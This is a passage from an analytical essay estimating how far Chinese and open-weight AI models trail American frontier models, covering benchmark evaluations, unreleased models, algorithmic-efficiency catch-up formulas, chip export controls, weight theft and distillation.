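The last four rows alone would suggest that V4 Pro is roughly level with Opus 4.6, but it is far behind on the first three. In PortBench, which CAISI built, a model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language, and hidden tests check the result. CTF-Archive-Diamond consists of 285 hard security puzzles. It is public, so benchmark secrecy can't fully explain V4 Pro's poor results, but DeepSeek didn't report a score on it.

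Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, object that these three benchmarks produce most of the gap and that each is flawed. CAISI ran only part of the security benchmark on V4 Pro and estimated the rest with its statistical model. PortBench is closed to outsiders, and CAISI scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public ranking. They prefer the ECI, where they see a gap of three to seven months since R1.

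The flaws matter less because the three results agree closely. Opus 4.6's odds of success are about 1.8 times V4 Pro's on the security puzzles, 1.9 times on PortBench and 2.0 times on ARC-AGI-2. Even without the estimated security score, V4 Pro would still be well behind Opus 4.6 on the other two benchmarks. CAISI also scored every model on ARC-AGI-2 in the same way, and it chose its benchmarks before it saw the results.

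Brand and Lambert's complaint about the test conditions is harder to answer. CAISI gave the models a command line, a simple loop and a fixed budget of tokens, while developers train their models to work in fuller environments such as Anthropic's Claude Code. Brand and Lambert contrast the poor results on such tests with the conversion of the JavaScript tool Bun to another programming language, a real project that involved a million lines of changes. Simple conditions probably lower all models' scores, but it isn't clear which models' scores they lower more. UK AISI thinks its own tests slightly underrate open-weight models because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them. Anthropic's models might gain just as much from Claude Code. Brand thinks open-weight models are closer to the frontier than Lambert does.

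The Decoder raises a different concern, that CAISI probably has a political agenda. This has some basis, because CAISI belongs to the Department of Commerce, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that "American AI dominates" when CAISI published an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025. But CAISI's methods leave limited room for bias. It ran V4 Pro on its own servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and checked that it could reproduce DeepSeek's result on GPQA Diamond.

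Two months later, CAISI found GLM-5.2 only six months behind. It had used a mathematics prompt supplied by Z.ai, without which the model's scores on those tests would have been 5% to 10% lower. A centre determined to make China look weak would hardly have done so. (Some of the fall from eight months to six may come from the choice of tests, since the list for GLM-5.2 doesn't include ARC-AGI-2.)

The evaluation of GLM-5.2 had a similar result to the earlier one. Z.ai's own results placed the model between Claude Opus 4.7, then two months old, and the newer Opus 4.8. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, well below Opus 4.6 and no better than V4 Pro, which was almost two months older. Two models are a small sample, but in both cases the developer's own results made the lag look several months shorter than independent tests did.

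### Unreleased models

Scores normally appear only after a release, so published leads leave out the time between finishing a model and releasing it. The correction is simple if both delays are known:

lead between finished models = lead between releases + leader's delay − follower's delay

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an article by the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that 218 days passed between the end of GPT-4's training and its release. If the first Chinese model to match GPT-4 came out as soon as it was ready, measuring from the end of GPT-4's training increases OpenAI's lead from 14 months to about 21. That is an upper estimate, since OpenAI spent some of those 218 days improving the model.

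The most important case of 2026 is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched on 7 April without making it generally available. Cloutier and colleagues assume that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February, 114 days before it released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Chinese developers seem to release their models sooner after finishing them. A commenter in the forum thread *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* guesses that Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.6 within a couple of weeks of finishing it. If Anthropic waited 114 days and Moonshot two weeks, the published lead would be 3.3 months too short. If Anthropic's delay is counted only to the April launch, the published lead would be 1.2 months too short.

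Followers sometimes delay releases too. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the cybersecurity risk. This makes the open-weight lag slightly longer than Z.ai's technical lag.

CAISI was able to test Mythos Preview, so it is possible to check how much an index misses by leaving it out:

| CAISI's test | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | GLM-5.2 |
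|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (turning known flaws into attacks) | 57% | 41% | 21% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 66% | 71% | 39% |
| PortBench | 80% | 78% | 42% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 90% | 81% | 75% |
| GPQA Diamond | 93% | 96% | 91% |

Sixteen days after Mythos Preview launched, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which did better than Mythos Preview on two of these five tests and nearly as well on PortBench. Leaving Mythos Preview out of an index of general ability therefore made little difference, at least once GPT-5.5 was out. The omission matters much more for attacks on software, where Mythos Preview was well ahead of any model the public could use. Developers have the most reason to restrict models with dangerous abilities, so published scores are probably least reliable for the abilities that could be used against a rival.

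Specialised systems can also be missing from published scores. Epoch AI's May 2026 table lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician as unreleased and gives it no ECI score. Outsiders know that it and Mythos Preview exist, but they can't correct for a model that a developer has never mentioned. A company that deliberately held models back could have a longer lead than any of these figures indicate.

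### Saturated tests

Saturated tests such as MMLU, on which the best models get nearly everything right, hide real leads, and the ranking of models on them becomes mostly luck. On one of CAISI's mathematics tests, GLM-5.2 scored 97.8% and Mythos Preview 95.0%. The test has 58 problems, so the difference is less than two problems, which is too small to show that GLM-5.2 is better at mathematics.

Item response theory accounts for this compression, but it can't recover information that a test doesn't contain. In CAISI's model, the information a task gives about a model's capability is proportional to p × (1 − p), where p is the model's chance of solving it. A task that a model solves 97% of the time gives about a ninth as much information as one it solves half the time. This is another reason three benchmarks had so much influence on the result for V4 Pro. On four of the other six, all the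 leading models scored 90% or more.

Replacing easy tests with harder ones can greatly widen a gap in scores. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports August 2026 scores on the Artificial Analysis index of 60 each for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 and 63 for Claude Opus 5. Artificial Analysis then changed the tests, and in the November scores that Ahmed reported, the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro had 47 points, 18 behind Claude Fable 5.2. Moonshot AI's models almost certainly didn't get worse, so the drop from 60 to 47 must mean that the new tests are much harder. Anthropic's newer model must account for some of the gap's growth from three points to 18, but the old tests probably also hid part of the difference.

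Cloutier and colleagues try to avoid saturation by dividing the record into three eras, each with benchmarks that were difficult at the time. In the reasoning era, open-weight models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, the first closed model of that era. In the current era of agents, which carry out long tasks with tools, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time halves from one era to the next.

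Three eras are too few to support that conclusion. They count Opus 4.5 as the start of the latest era, but GPT-5.2, released 17 days later, did better on their tests, and an open-weight model took six months to pass it. Measured that way, the lag fell from 8.5 months to six, which is much less than a halving. Their method also measures how long open-weight models take to match the first model of an era, and by then the frontier has moved on. Still, their results are evidence that catch-up times of around half a year are not just a product of saturated tests.

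### Test scores and useful work

Even a difficult, private test covers only a sample of the work people want done. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) warns that a single figure for the gap between open and closed models hides which abilities each has. Cloutier and colleagues preferred Claude Fable 5 for their daily work, even though Kimi K3 outscored it on their own set of benchmarks. They attribute this to Anthropic's better software around the model and to the limits of benchmarks, where developers can raise their scores by training on similar tasks.

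Large American companies also have more business customers and learn from how those customers use their models. This could make their models better at messy tasks that no benchmark covers, so the lag in practical work is probably longer than the lag in scores. Nobody has measured how many months the practical lag is, and preferences at one firm are weak evidence. Scores and usefulness also differ among American models. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the same benchmarks, but Cloutier and colleagues report that users found Opus 4.5 more reliable.

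Price favours the followers. UK AISI compared the cost of tasks that both models in a pair always solved. At list prices, Claude Opus 4.5 cost about 45 times as much per task as DeepSeek V4 Pro ($12.50 versus $0.28). A user with a fixed budget could therefore give the cheaper model many more attempts.

UK AISI and CAISI reported that Kimi K3 succeeded once in 10 attempts at the simulated network attack. If its true chance of success is 10% per attempt and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in 10 is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, about the same as the best models' chance in a single attempt. But extra attempts help only when failure is harmless and success is easy to recognise. A real company might notice the first failed attack and shut the attacker out.

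### How far to correct the published figures

For open-weight and Chinese models, the published lags are probably too short, but by months, not years. Epoch AI's average of four months since January 2026 needs the largest correction because its rule counts a follower as having caught up too easily. Its stricter figure of six months is a better starting point. The evidence from private benchmarks and CAISI's evaluations justifies adding one or two months, which gives a lag of about seven or eight months between released models. The private benchmarks' own figure of eight to 10 months is too high to use directly, given how the group counted and the faults in hosting. Epoch AI's seven-month average for China needs a smaller correction, perhaps a month.

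For judging a decisive strategic advantage, the lead should also include the time between finishing a model and releasing it. Evidence from Mythos suggests that this adds roughly one to three months, so the best American models may be eight to 11 months ahead when finished. At 14 ECI points a year, that is a lead of about nine to 13 points. The true lead could be even longer for attacks on software, because developers restrict their strongest models.

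Leads among American companies need little correction on average. These companies all train towards benchmarks and keep finished models private for a while, so the errors should largely cancel out. A company that kept its models private much longer than its rivals would be an exception.

With the correction, events would have to move 33 to 45 times faster than in the industrial age, instead of 60 times, for a lead to match Kokotajlo's 30 years. This makes a dominant lead somewhat easier to imagine, but the required speedup is still far larger than any error in the scores.

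## Why reaching a known capability costs less than reaching it first

Chinese developers have stayed about half a year behind the American frontier with far less hardware. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice and writes about AI risk, estimates that the US has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China. A follower can keep up with less because a capability takes fewer resources to reach once somebody else has reached it. Better methods and data reduce the training computation required, and the follower avoids some of the first mover's mistakes. This saving in cost, computation or risk is called the second-mover advantage.

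### The catch-up formula

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of training computation buys. Suppose a leader reaches some capability with C FLOP, and efficiency then improves so that the required computation falls by a factor of g each year. After t years, the capability requires

C ÷ gᵗ

A follower with 1/R of the leader's computation can afford C ÷ R, so it reaches the capability when gᵗ = R. Taking logarithms gives its lag in years:

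t = ln R ÷ ln g

For R = 16, the lag depends heavily on g:

| Yearly fall in required computation (g) | Lag |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 48 months |
| 3 times | 30 months |
| 6 times | 19 months |
| 13 times | 13 months |
| 60 times | 8 months |

The lag grows with the logarithm of R, so it increases much more slowly than the follower's disadvantage in computation. At g = 6, a follower with 1/256 of the leader's computation needs 37 months, only twice as long as one with 1/16.

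The formula applies when the follower's computation stays constant. If it grows by a factor of h each year, the lag becomes ln R ÷ (ln g + ln h). At g = 6, a follower that doubles its computation every year needs 13 months instead of 19.

According to 80,000 Hours, researchers estimate that computing power alone should put China about 13 months behind, which corresponds to g = 13 in the simple formula. 80,000 Hours puts the actual lag at six and a half months, which would require g to be about 170, more than almost any published estimate. Part of the discrepancy arises because R = 16 compares the two countries' total AI computing power rather than two training runs. By Epoch AI's rough estimates, GPT-5 took about 11 times as much training computation as Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. But using 11 for R only reduces the lag at g = 13 to a little over 11 months. Much of the remaining difference may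 come from distillation, which the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates closes about half the gap.

### GPT-4, DeepSeek-V3 and other pairs

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4. DeepSeek used 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a sixth as much, to train DeepSeek-V3, which it released 21 months later. Solving the formula for g gives

g = R^(1/t) = 6.2^(1/1.79) ≈ 2.8

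This is a minimum, because V3 did much more than match GPT-4. It scores 136.5 on the ECI, and GPT-4 scores 125.8. (Epoch AI gives the original V3 and its March 2025 update the same score. If the score really belongs to the update, the minimum is 2.5.)

Alibaba's Qwen2-72B allows a fairer comparison because it almost exactly matched GPT-4's score. The table below applies the formula to this pair and several others for which Epoch AI estimates the training computation.

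| Earlier model | Later model | Months between releases | Ratio of computation | Implied g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (125.8) | Qwen2-72B (125.3) | 15 | 7 | 4.8 |
| GPT-4 (125.8) | Microsoft's Phi-4 (130.8) | 21 | 23 | at least 5.9 |
| GPT-4 (125.8) | DeepSeek-V3 (136.5) | 21 | 6 | at least 2.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (141.6) | Updated DeepSeek-R1 (141.8) | 3 | 8 | about 4,000 |
| Grok 4 (147.4) | Kimi K2.5 (148.2) | 7 | 86 | at least 3,200 |

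The last two results are implausible as yearly rates. Anthropic and DeepSeek used different methods, and DeepSeek's needed less computation for this particular score. The formula treats that difference between companies as if it were three months of progress and then extends it over a year. Such differences distort the result much less over 15 or 21 months.

A developer using far less computation sometimes reaches nearly the same score first. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, took an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than 100 times as much as DeepSeek's V3, and scored only 0.7 points higher. At g = 6, a developer with DeepSeek's computation should have needed more than two and a half years to match GPT-4.5, but DeepSeek had reached V3's score two months before GPT-4.5's release.

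### Published rates

Researchers try to average out such oddities by using many models. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, lists several older results. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown (2020) found that the computation needed to reach a given performance in image recognition halved every 16 months, while Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2022) put the figure at nine months. A 2024 study led by Anson Ho found a halving time of about eight months for language models. These halving times correspond to g values of 1.7, 2.5 and 2.8, respectively.

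The last figure, usually rounded to a factor of three per year, became the standard one. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), an online essay, quotes two similar figures. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed a factor of four per year in 2025, and a study of the price of running open models suggested a factor of three. But Ho's 2024 study covered only the pre-training of models from 2012 to 2023, so it left out the post-training that produced reasoning models.

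Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used the method behind the ECI to get a newer estimate. They assumed that

capability = k × ln(training computation) + b

Here k is how much extra computation helps when the methods stay the same, and b is the quality of the methods and data. To find k, they used three generations of Meta's Llama models. Each generation includes models of several sizes that Meta trained in the same way, so the differences in capability within it should come from computation. The average k was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so a developer could keep capability constant while cutting its computation by

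g = e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6 times a year

The estimate depends heavily on k. The first two Llama generations give 5 and 4 times a year, but Llama 3.1 gives 20, and the full uncertainty range is 1 to 50. When Ho and colleagues tracked the models with the best methods instead of those with the highest scores, their central estimate was 9 times a year.

Their equation can also correct the comparison between GPT-4 and V3 for the difference in score. On their scale, the 20 ECI points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 units, so V3's lead of almost 11 points over GPT-4 is about 0.45. With k = 0.168, a developer using unchanged methods would have needed 15 times as much computation to gain that much. DeepSeek also used one-sixth as much computation as OpenAI, so the total reduction in computation was about 90-fold over 21 months, or 12-fold per year. The k values of the three Llama generations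 give reductions of between 10-fold and 23-fold per year.

DeepSeek's progress is a useful check because it involves only one company. V3.2, released 11 months after V3, scored eight points higher with a quarter more computation. By the same method, that is an efficiency gain of about seven times a year.

The highest of the well-known estimates comes from Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI. For each of a series of score levels on the Artificial Analysis index, Scher found the models that had reached it with the least computation up to that point, then fitted a line through them to estimate how fast the computation needed fell. The median across levels was a 16-fold fall per year, and an average that gave more weight to levels with better data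 was 57-fold. Scher's best guess was 20-fold, with an 80% range from 2 to 200.

The estimates varied by capability level, from 2 times a year to almost 30,000. The highest came from a level that xAI's Grok 3 reached in February 2025 with an enormous training run. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level a week later with about a tenth of the computation. Scher acknowledges that algorithms had not become 10 times better in that week.

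Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind and one of Ho's co-authors, objected that the result depended on models such as Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, which used a lot of computation to make up for inefficient methods. Scher left both out and got a median of 16 again and a weighted average of 44, and Shah withdrew that objection. He still thought the estimates were too high but agreed that three times a year was too low for catching up. Their predictions of the fall over the year to September 2026 were much closer than the headline numbers, with a central figure of 20-fold for Scher and 13-fold for Shah.

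| Estimate | What it measures | Times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho's 2024 study | Pre-training, 2012 to 2023 | 3 |
| Ho and colleagues | Models with the highest scores | 6 |
| Ho and colleagues | Models with the best methods | 9 |
| Scher, median | Cheapest model at each score level, 2023 to 2025 | 16 |
| Scher, weighted average | Cheapest model at each score level, 2023 to 2025 | 57 |

Much of the spread arises because the estimates measure different things. Ho and colleagues wanted to measure how far improved methods advance the frontier. They excluded models known to be distilled, because a distilled model's training run doesn't include the computation used to train the larger model it learned from. Scher wanted to estimate how soon others can reproduce a capability cheaply, and included distilled models because followers do learn from existing ones.

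Other differences are measurement errors that make following seem to take less computation than it does. Later models have had more training aimed at the benchmarks. Many are also reasoning models, which use less computation in training but more every time they answer. Scher compared two Alibaba models released seven and a half months apart, and the newer one did better with about a tenth of the training computation. That is equivalent to a roughly 40-fold reduction per year within one company, but the newer model wrote so many more tokens per answer that it cost more to run.

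For followers, a g of about 10 to 15 seems most plausible. Shah's forecast and the corrected comparison of GPT-4 and V3 fall in that range, and Scher's median is just above it. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an opinion piece, also estimates 10, with an 80% range from 2 to 50. At R = 16, a g of 10 to 15 means a lag of 12 to 14 months.

### Where the saving comes from

Cheaper hardware is the easiest saving to separate from the rest, because it lowers the price of each operation but not the number of operations, so it isn't part of g. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives an example. Training a program to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The computation that a dollar buys doubled about every two years, which cut the cost by a factor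 of 4. The computation required for image recognition halved every nine months, which cut it by another factor of 40. Together these give a 160-fold reduction, close to the actual fall of at least 200-fold. The reduction factor from better algorithms was therefore about 10 times the factor from better chips.

A follower can also skip experiments. Estimates of training computation usually cover only a model's final training run, so g doesn't include this saving either. Suppose a leader uses four times as much computation on experiments as on the final run, and a follower can skip three-quarters of the experiments. The follower then needs two units of computation for every five the leader used, even if its algorithms are no better.

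A follower probably saves the most by skipping the largest experiments. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review by University of Chicago researchers, who found that the most important past advances took a lot of computation to develop and test. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale. A first mover therefore has to run large tests that fail. How many of these a follower avoids depends on how much it can learn about what worked.

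Even a follower that learns nothing about the method knows that the result is possible. This knowledge makes a failed project less likely and the expense easier to justify to investors, though it doesn't reduce the computation needed for a successful run. The first mover has to spend the money without knowing whether the capability is within reach. The value of this knowledge is hard to measure. R1 is one of the better examples of a follower that had it, since o1 had already shown that large-scale reinforcement learning could produce a strong reasoning model.

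Better data may account for more of the fall in required computation than better algorithms do. If efficiency improved 10-fold each year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which OpenAI released almost six years earlier. Epoch AI's essay says the designs of the two models probably do not differ enough to explain this. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on fairly raw web pages, while developers now filter their data heavily and add text written by other models for the tasks they care about. Some of these improvements are possible only because someone has already trained a stronger model. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the abilities of Google's BERT with 3% of its training computation, but its developers needed BERT to train it.

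### Why cheap following is not overtaking

Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of improved algorithms. The access effect is that a given capability requires less investment, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given investment buys more capability, so the leader, which can use the same algorithms, also moves further ahead.

The equation that Ho and colleagues use shows why the second effect prevents the first from closing the gap. If both developers have equally good methods, b is the same for both, and the gap in capability is

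k × ln R = 0.168 × ln 16 ≈ 0.47

This is about 11 ECI points, and it doesn't depend on b. Suppose the leader has 150 points, the follower has 139, and neither gets more computation. Better methods raise both scores by about 7 points a year. The follower reaches 150 after 19 months, as the formula predicts for g = 6, but by then the leader has 161. Better methods eventually let the follower reach every capability with the computation it has, but it stays 11 points behind the leader.

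The score gap between open-weight and closed models averaged 8 points in early 2026, somewhat less than this example predicts. Uncertainty in k alone could explain the difference.

Pilz and colleagues start with a simple case in which developers' spending stays constant, everyone has the same methods, and nobody can use another developer's model. In practice, leaders increase their spending, which widens the gap. OpenAI spent about $4.6 million on computation to train GPT-3 in 2020 and reportedly up to $100 million on GPT-4. Each time a leader doubles its computation relative to a follower, the gap grows by almost 3 ECI points and, at g = 6, the lag by nearly five months.

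Because following costs less, later developers can close the gap with the leader on tasks where performance has a ceiling. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so more computation gains the leader almost nothing, and followers catch up completely. But Pilz and colleagues point out that even a small remaining advantage can be worth a lot in contests where one side's gain is the other's loss, such as trading and litigation. Military competition could work the same way.

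To overtake a leader, a follower needs more computation or better methods than the leader has. V3's near tie with GPT-4.5 shows that better methods can sometimes make up for having little computation. But improvements that everyone shares can't put a follower ahead, however fast they come. Short lags are therefore good evidence that capabilities spread quickly, but weak evidence that a follower will take the lead.

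### What would make the advantage shrink

Followers would take longer to catch up if algorithmic progress slowed. At g = 2, a follower with a sixteenth of the leader's computation would need four years. The leader would also improve more slowly, so its lead in capability would be no larger, but it would have much more time to use that lead.

Secrecy could lengthen the lag even if progress continued at the same pace. If followers learn each new method s years after the leader, the lag becomes

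t = s + ln R ÷ ln g

so a delay of four months adds four months to the lag. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019 but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. Methods now spread mainly through leaks, staff who change employers, and independent discovery. Secrecy also makes it harder for followers to know which experiments to skip.

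Some improvements may work only for developers with a lot of computation. Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by comparing the LSTM, an older type of language model, with the transformer, the design behind today's models. For the same performance, the transformer needed 6.3 times less computation at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. If the advantage kept growing at that rate, a developer with a sixteenth of the leader's computation would get only about a third of the leader's efficiency gain. When the researchers extended their results to the scale of modern training runs, improvements that depend on scale made up 88% of the total gain, measured in logarithms.

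That last step is a large extrapolation, because the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP and a run like GPT-4's is more than 10 million times larger. The experiments also didn't cover post-training or better data. DeepSeek's V3 and V3.2 were competitive with models that probably took several times as much computation to train, so dependence on scale hasn't been a serious obstacle for the company so far. It could become one if leaders scale up their training runs much faster than followers do.

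Running costs could also reduce the follower's advantage, since a model that is cheap to train isn't necessarily cheap to run. Scher thinks this matters little for dangerous abilities, and cites a study in which AI models developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each. Shah replies that running costs do matter for economically useful work near the frontier. Both could be right, because an attacker may need only one success, while automating a large part of an economy or a research programme would require running an enormous number of copies. A follower with a sixteenth of the leader's chips could run only a sixteenth as many copies, even if it matched the leader on every benchmark.

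## How followers catch up

To benefit from better methods, a follower must learn about them and have the chips to use them. Followers work out much themselves, but they also get methods, training data and hardware from the leader, with or without its consent. How long a lead could become therefore depends partly on which of these channels the leader is able and willing to close.

### Papers, staff and products

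The leading American companies now publish little about how they train their best models, but they can't stop others from publishing. DeepSeek's paper on R1 gave every developer a working recipe for reasoning models, and open weights let anyone use a strong model to produce training data. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* gives the example of Thinking Machines, a US start-up that pre-trained its model Inkling independently but used text generated by Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 to begin its post-training.

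Staff who change employer take their knowledge with them. *High stakes for nations in the great AI race* describes how American companies pay huge sums for people who know how a competitor achieved some capability, so knowledge circulates slowly and at high cost. In the summer of 2025, Meta hired several OpenAI researchers for its new division, including Trapit Bansal, who had worked on o1. Meta recovered less than a year later with the release of Muse Spark, though its money and chips also helped. A leader can do little to stop staff leaving for competitors, because California, where most of these companies have their headquarters, doesn't enforce contracts that forbid it. A company can pay its staff more, tell fewer of them its secrets or sue over stolen documents, but people who leave still remember which experiments failed.

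A product can also show that something is possible, as o1 did, and a leader can prevent this only by not selling the product. An older case is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that outsiders had nearly reproduced it after seven months. They were mostly academics at the University of Washington, who started from DeepMind's conference presentation because the full paper wasn't out yet.

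### Theft

In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres while he had ties to two Chinese companies. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) lists insiders and computer intrusions among the ways Chinese companies could get algorithms, training data and hardware details.

Stolen weights would be much more useful than stolen documents, because whoever had them could run the model at once. No theft of a leading American model's weights is publicly known. But in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a report for the Institute for Progress (IFP), Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) think that well-resourced state-backed groups could already steal such weights and that AI companies couldn't stop them. They recommend much stricter security, but say that no commercial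 AI data centre comes close to the strictest level defined by the research organisation RAND. Theft is the only way a follower could eliminate a lead of any length overnight, and the leader can build the security to prevent it only slowly.

### Chips

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and it and its allies restrict exports of the machines that make them. Fist and colleagues estimate that the American side produces 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China but has access to only about 10 times as much as China does. Much of the difference comes from American chips that Chinese companies buy legally, obtain through smugglers or rent in foreign data centres. Foreign factories may also have made chips for companies that were secretly acting for Chinese buyers.

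Renting is the largest of these routes, according to 80,000 Hours. US rules stop Nvidia from selling its best chips to Chinese companies, but those companies still rent the same chips abroad, mostly in Malaysia and Singapore. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, uses a cluster in Norway, and Tencent has a rental deal with the American company Oracle. The White House has claimed that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips in Thailand. China's embassy called the accusations "entirely unfounded" (Heffernan, 2026, *United States vs China*).

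The controls can work even though China keeps producing strong models. In *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, an April 2025 ChinaTalk article, the researcher Lennart Heim explains that controls affect a single training run less than a whole industry. A developer with few chips can still put most of them into one good model, but it then has fewer left for experiments and for serving customers. Benchmark scores therefore understate the controls' effect on China's AI industry.

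The controls aren't the only reason for the shortage. Heffernan cites a Goldman Sachs projection that the largest American technology companies will invest about $764 billion in 2026, 7.5 times the $102 billion projected for China's. If a dollar bought the same amount of computation in both countries, this difference in investment would explain about half of the 16-fold American advantage. The catch-up formula is lag = ln R ÷ ln g, where R is the leader's advantage in computation and g is the factor by which the computation a capability requires falls each year. With g = 13, the lag is 9.4 months for R = 7.5 and 13 months for R = 16. On these assumptions, the controls account for three or four months of lag. They could account for more, because Chinese companies might invest more if they could buy the best chips.

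### What distillation can teach

Distillation uses the answers of a stronger model, the teacher, to train another model, the student. It usually works like this:

1. The student's developer writes prompts for the skills it wants, such as repairing software.
2. It records the teacher's answers, along with the teacher's reasoning if that is visible.
3. It throws out bad examples, for instance code that fails its tests.
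4. It trains the student to predict the recorded text, one token at a time.

Training in the last step lowers the quantity

loss = −(average of ln q)

where q is the probability that the student gives to the token the teacher actually wrote. A token that the student expected with a probability of 50% adds 0.69 to the sum before averaging, and one it expected with 90% adds only 0.11. The student therefore learns mostly from the places where the teacher's choice surprised it.

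A student can learn this way with much less computation than reinforcement learning needs. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, reinforcement learning has to generate about 1,000 answers to get one that earns a reward, while a teacher can supply a correct solution in one. The saving has grown as firms have come to rely more on reinforcement learning. *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that reinforcement learning and related techniques now take more than half of American firms' computing resources, up from a twentieth in early 2024. The article also cites a small model whose score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after it learned from 800,000 examples by DeepSeek's strongest model.

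The student doesn't get the teacher's weights, design or training data, and it learns little about skills that the prompts didn't cover. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) explains that the result also depends on how many answers the developer can collect and on its own computation. Fist and colleagues add that a student much smaller than its teacher benefits less, so a shortage of chips also limits what a follower can gain from distillation. A student that only imitates can't learn to do what its teacher can't, so it needs its own reinforcement learning to go further.

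*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that developers now use distilled data mainly to give a model a starting point, and that the large gains come from reinforcement learning afterwards. The starting point still matters because reinforcement learning works only if the model sometimes succeeds. The essay also suggests that Chinese developers distil because it is cheaper and less trouble than paying human experts in China for similar data. Without distillation, they would face higher costs but could still make progress.

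### The accusations and the denials

OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models in January 2025, soon after R1 came out. Wildeford and Bearman report in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each published evidence of large-scale distillation by Chinese companies in February 2026. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges (a prompt and its answer) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, Anthropic published much larger figures.

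| Anthropic's disclosure | Company | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | over 150,000 |
| February 2026 | Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million |
| February 2026 | MiniMax | over 13 million |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | over 151 million in three months |
| September 2026 | Five companies, including Alibaba | over 180 million in five months |

These counts come from Anthropic's own records, so outsiders can't check them, and Anthropic campaigns for tighter controls on China. The number of exchanges is also a poor guide to how much a developer gained from them. DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges in the February disclosure, but two months later it released V4 Pro, one of the strongest Chinese models of the spring. It may have picked its prompts carefully, trained on other models' outputs, or not needed Claude much.

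Ahmed reports that the Chinese laboratories deny wrongdoing. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai defends distillation as an accepted industry technique. That is true of distillation in general, and the American think tank CNAS (2026) gives examples of developers distilling their own models and of OpenAI selling tools for it. The American companies object to distillation without permission, in breach of their terms of use. In a memo of 23 April 2026, the White House took their side and accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale campaigns", but it also conceded that distilled models don't match the full performance of the originals, as Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026) points out.

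Some of the best evidence that distillation matters comes from China. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, told his staff in July 2026 that the company wouldn't distil other companies' models, because a company that relied on distillation could narrow the gap but would struggle to overtake the leader. He acknowledged that the decision was making ByteDance fall behind, which he would have had little reason to say if distillation were useless.

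### The Institute for Progress estimate

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* describes how IFP estimated the effect of distillation on the American lead. IFP started from an estimate that the top American laboratories have 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, counting what the Chinese laboratories rent abroad. From the historical relationship between computing power and capability, it calculated that this advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. It then estimated, from limited evidence such as DeepSeek's experiments with R1, that distillation lets the Chinese laboratories make up about 6.5 of those months. That leaves about 6.5 months, close to the measured lead.

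In the catch-up formula, with g at 13, a lag of 6.5 months corresponds to

R = 13^(6.5 ÷ 12) ≈ 4

so distillation has the same effect as four times as many chips, which is also how 80,000 Hours describes it. A g of 13 is within the plausible range of 10 to 15 for followers.

The size of the American advantage is a weaker point. The next table uses two other estimates of R, with g still at 13 and an assumed actual lag of 6.5 months.

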